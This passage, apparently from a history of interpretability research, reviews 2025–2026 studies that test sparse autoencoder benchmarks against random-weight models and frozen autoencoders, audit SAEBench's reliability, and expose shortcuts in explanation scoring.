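An autoencoder's benchmark score means little without a random baseline. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, from May 2026, David Chanin tested an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B with random weights. A classifier using its five most helpful latents for each task was right 74% of the time, compared with 86% for the trained autoencoder and about 50% for guessing. The random autoencoder therefore achieved two thirds of the trained one's improvement over guessing. It scored this well because the test uses labels to pick the best five of 16,384 latents, and with that many random directions, a few will correlate with almost any concept.

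From 2025 on, several groups measured baseline scores by randomising the language model or the autoencoder. Others checked whether repeated runs of a benchmark produced the same results, and whether an explanation's score depended on what the explanation said.

### Language models with random weights

In January 2025 Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) posted *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Anthropic had run a similar control in 2023 with its scrambled one-layer model. Heap and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, each in five versions:

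- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with fresh random numbers in every weight matrix, drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained weights;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back) left in place;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a control, which was the trained model with random noise in place of each token's vector, drawn anew at every occurrence.

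The other random models always start with the same vector for the word "small", but the control uses a different vector each time the word appears, so a latent cannot detect it.

For each autoencoder, they had Llama 3.1 70B explain 100 latents and then scored the explanations by fuzzing, in which a language model reads an explanation and a passage with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens activate the latent. The trained and random models had similar scores, and the control scored far lower. The pattern was the same for detection, where the scorer sees an unmarked passage and judges whether it activates the latent at all. Reconstruction measures were also much closer between the trained and random models than between either and the control. Loss recovered can't be compared, because a random model predicts text very poorly with or without an autoencoder. Training some of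 the autoencoders on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results.

A random model has learned nothing, but its activations still carry information about its input. If an activation is a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but leaves the coefficients z as sparse as before. Random layers may also add sparsity. When Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian noise through a random two-layer network, autoencoders could describe the output almost as sparsely as the network's output from sparse data. They did not establish whether preserved or added sparsity matters more in a transformer.

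The latents in the trained and random models looked different. The printed examples from the random versions of the largest model include latents for "small", "tasks", "papers" and "Stark", while a latent from layer 8 of the trained model responded to phrases about economic development. To measure this difference across many latents, the team took each latent's strongest examples and computed the share p of its total activation that fell on each token. The entropy −Σ p log₂ p is 0 if one token gets all the activation, and 3 if eight tokens share it equally. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. The control also had high entropy, but nobody could explain its latents, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of abstraction. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, however, only the trained version had latents that were both spread over many tokens and easy to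 explain.

This is strong evidence against average autointerpretability scores, but much weaker evidence against autoencoders. If a random model represents little besides which token it is reading, a good autoencoder should find single-token directions there. The score fails because a latent for "small" scores as well as a latent for an idea. It was also insensitive to the quality of the autoencoder. On Pythia-1B, a tiny dictionary with only four latents active per token reconstructed activations clearly worse than the usual one, but its latents scored about the same. Tests with known answers distinguish trained models from random ones better, as the board-game scores of Karvonen and colleagues had shown.

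Heap and colleagues came to hold roughly this view. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that autoencoders seemed to give "limited insights into the computational structure" that a model had learned. In the revised version, they deny that their result shows this failure and attribute the result to the evaluation methods. They also changed the title from a claim about sparse autoencoders to one about the metrics.

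### Autoencoders with frozen parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder. They began with artificial data whose features they knew, as Sharkey and colleagues had in 2022. Their data had 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. This gave 32 features per dimension, compared with two in the 2022 data.

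When all features were equally common, BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders explained 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the autoencoders explained 71% of the variance, and BatchTopK recovered 297 features (9%) and JumpReLU 225 (7%). Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

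This is a clear case of good reconstruction with the wrong directions, but the data were unusually hard. By the compressed sensing formula from the start of this history, k log(n/k), recovering 20 active features out of 3,200 takes roughly 100 dimensions, up to a constant factor, and the data had exactly 100. For the December 2022 toy data, the formula gives 23 dimensions, and those data had 256. Plain TopK still recovered the features much better than the other designs, so the task was not hopeless. TopK also did best on *SynthSAEBench*, where its MMCS was 0.64 with 20 active latents, compared with 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.44 for JumpReLU. The original abstract says that autoencoders "fail at their core task", but the revised paper limits this claim to three of the four designs.

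For the experiments on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with 32 latents per dimension. They compared ordinary training with three restricted versions:

- In the frozen decoder, every latent's direction keeps its random starting value, and only the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
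- In the frozen encoder, the weights that decide what each latent responds to stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

The table gives results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma, with 160 active latents per token. The probing scores use the single best latent for each concept, and the editing scores come from SAEBench's RAVEL test.

| | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
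|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On interpretability, measured by detection, the soft-frozen version averaged 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

The abstract reports that the baselines "match" trained autoencoders, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the baseline's probing score comes from the frozen decoder and its editing score from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline did that well on both. Across all layers and designs, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three training runs per version, the other comparisons don't establish that the baselines performed equally well.

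The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because every latent can turn a good part of the way from its random starting direction towards a feature. If a feature f is at right angles to a starting direction r, the direction 0.8r + 0.6f has length one, just satisfies the limit, and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with f. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction, so no latent can match it closely. But a latent can still match it partially, and its encoder is unconstrained. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, and freezing the directions completely lowered it to about 0.55, so letting the directions turn seems to have helped.

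### Which tests notice a random autoencoder

Two of Chanin's checks help explain these results. In one, he shuffled the decoder directions of a trained Gemma Scope autoencoder, so that each latent responded to the same text but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. In the other, he made both the encoder and the decoder random and set one threshold for all latents to keep the usual number active.

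| Test | Trained | Decoder shuffled | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with five latents | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Interpretability | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Editing (RAVEL) | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The probing and interpretability tests don't use the decoder, so shuffling it doesn't affect their scores. The frozen decoder's good scores on these tests are much less surprising given that the encoder was free to learn which texts each latent should respond to. The frozen encoder is the informative baseline for both tests, and its scores were clearly worse. On interpretability, only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, while the fully trained latents averaged 0.90.

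The fully random autoencoder scored below the trained one on every test, including a larger version of the probing test. So the benchmarks can distinguish a trained autoencoder from a random one, at least on this layer of Gemma, but the random one still scores high on probing and interpretability. Without this baseline, a reader could easily take a score of 0.74 as evidence of a weak but meaningful dictionary.

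The editing test has a different problem. Its score averages success at changing the intended answer and success at leaving the other answers unchanged, so an edit that does nothing can get about half marks. One of the frozen autoencoders for Llama explained none of the variance and probed at chance, yet it scored 0.49 on editing, against 0.53 for the fully trained one. At that layer, being "competitive on causal editing" is therefore almost no evidence that an autoencoder works.

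A defender of autoencoders could also reply that latents are meaningful in groups, as they were in the board games. Korznikov and colleagues give two answers. First, people who label or steer with a single latent assume that it means something by itself. Second, the best baselines were still only 3 to 8% behind when a probe could use five latents. The first answer seems right, but the second is weaker because five latents are few compared with the number used to describe a chessboard.

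Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the three restricted versions alongside any new design, with the same data and settings, and reporting the gap between their scores and the new design's on each test instead of a single pass or fail. They end by saying, much as Heap and colleagues did, that their work criticizes evaluation methods and does not pass judgment on autoencoders themselves.

### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

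Sharkey and colleagues had hoped in 2022 that agreement between dictionaries would indicate that they had found the true features. Paulo and Belrose tested this in 2025 by training the same autoencoder on the same data from different random starts. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports that only about 30% of the features in their experiment were shared between runs.

Two dictionaries can share few latents even if every latent in both is correct, because each may have room for only some of the model's features. If a model has 100,000 equally useful features and each dictionary holds a random 30,000 of them, the two will share about 30% of their latents. The reasoning of 2022, by which most of the latents in at least one of the dictionaries must be wrong, assumes that a dictionary has room for every feature. Low agreement is therefore poor evidence that a particular latent is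 meaningless, though it is good evidence against treating one dictionary as the list of a model's features. If one dictionary has no latent for deception, a dictionary trained from another random start may have one, so it is worth checking before drawing a conclusion.

High agreement isn't proof either, as Nanda's thousands of rare latents with a shared encoder direction had shown in 2023.

### An audit of SAEBench

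Chanin, who helped build SAEBench, audited six of its measures in three ways. He first ran each measure five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. If the scores have a standard deviation of s, two autoencoders tested once each must differ by about 3.9s for the difference to be statistically significant at the 95% level.

| Measure | Average score | Smallest convincing difference |
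|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing on 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For the last measure, the smallest convincing difference is nearly as large as the score.

He then scored autoencoders throughout training. With 500 latents removed, the scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell as training went on, as if an untrained autoencoder were better. He also trained four slightly different versions of a Matryoshka autoencoder from three random starts each. Only seven of 34 scores were reliable enough to distinguish the four versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other scores, a different version did best with each random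 start.

The last check used artificial data with 16,384 known features, so Chanin could include a perfect autoencoder built from the true directions. Spurious correlation removal, at its standard setting, ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. Targeted probe perturbation scores did not correlate with how well an autoencoder's directions matched the true ones. Probing scores tracked this match reasonably well, but stopped distinguishing between good autoencoders long before they were perfect.

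Chanin advises against using the two failed measures at all and prefers the version of probing that uses 113 datasets. Their failure also weakens some conclusions about autoencoder designs. For example, the large lead of hierarchical autoencoders on spurious correlation removal now needs support from another test. Their lead on absorption is unaffected, because he did not audit that measure.

### How explanation scores depend on the pipeline

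van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, looked more closely at autointerpretability scores in July 2026. For about 250 latents in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, they varied four things that should ideally matter little: the collection of text, the random draw of examples from it, the model that writes the explanation, and the wording of the explanation. They did this for four kinds of score, including fuzzing, detection and OpenAI's original simulation score.

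They measured reliability as the share of the variance that comes from lasting differences between latents:

reliability = variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within a latent)

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between latents. If the variance is 0.04 between latents and 0.01 between draws for the same latent, reliability is 0.8. On new draws of examples, the reliability of simulation scores was about zero in both models. Detection scores were the most stable overall, but their reliability on new draws was only 0.18 in one model and 0.07 in the other. Simulation and detection scores changed little when the explanation was reworded, but the reliability of fuzzing scores was only about 0.25 after rewording.

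The ten highest-scoring latents on one draw did not reliably overlap with those on another. This matters to anyone who picks latents by score for steering or close study. On Pythia, the draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the autoencoder's design for less than 7%. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that differences between papers may reflect the pipeline more than the autoencoders.

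That conclusion holds better for some comparisons than for others. Noise from random draws largely cancels in an average over many latents. If each latent's score varies by 0.3 between draws, the average of 250 varies by only about 0.02, and Chanin found that the average over 1,000 latents was very repeatable. The effect of changing the text collection doesn't cancel, and it moved the average simulation score on Pythia between 0.57 and 0.71. So two papers that use different text are hard to compare, but one paper that tests two designs on the same text and enough latents may still be informative. The small share for design could also mean that the designs are about equally interpretable, as DeepMind's human raters found in 2024.

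The team recommends repeating the evaluation over several random draws and being cautious with scores whose reliability is below 0.5. It also recommends that papers state the text collection, how they chose examples, the number of draws and the explainer model.

### Scoring without the explanation

In October 2026, Xupeng Chen showed in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that a rule can do well on common test data without reading any explanation. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes latents and their explanations, stores fuzzing tests built from 17-token passages. In 91% of the passages that activate a latent, the strongest activation is on the middle token, so the pipeline nearly always marks that token. It almost never marks the middle token in passages that don't activate the latent.

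Chen tried the rule "say yes if the middle token is marked" on 500 random latents of GPT-2 small. It was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of passage, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had read the explanations. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code. A rule that only counted the marks, regardless of their exact positions, reached 96.9%.

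This doesn't show that the language models used the shortcut. They rarely followed the middle-token rule in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. The low scores of Heap and colleagues' control also suggest that they didn't rely on marks alone, since a scorer that did should have scored well there too. The risk is greater for scorers trained on such data. A small scorer trained on the stored passages lost 63% of its score on ordinary passages, and the same network trained without any explanations reached 83% of the original score on the stored passages.

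Chen recommends reporting every score next to that of the best rule that ignores the explanation, and checking that the score drops sharply when the explanations are shuffled among latents. On passages cut at random points, where the peak could be anywhere, a commercial model called Jev predicted activations with a correlation of 0.33 from the right explanations and 0.01 from shuffled ones. For an open model with 8 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.02. The explanations carry information about when latents are active, but considerably less than a score near 0.8 or 0.9 on the usual tests might suggest.
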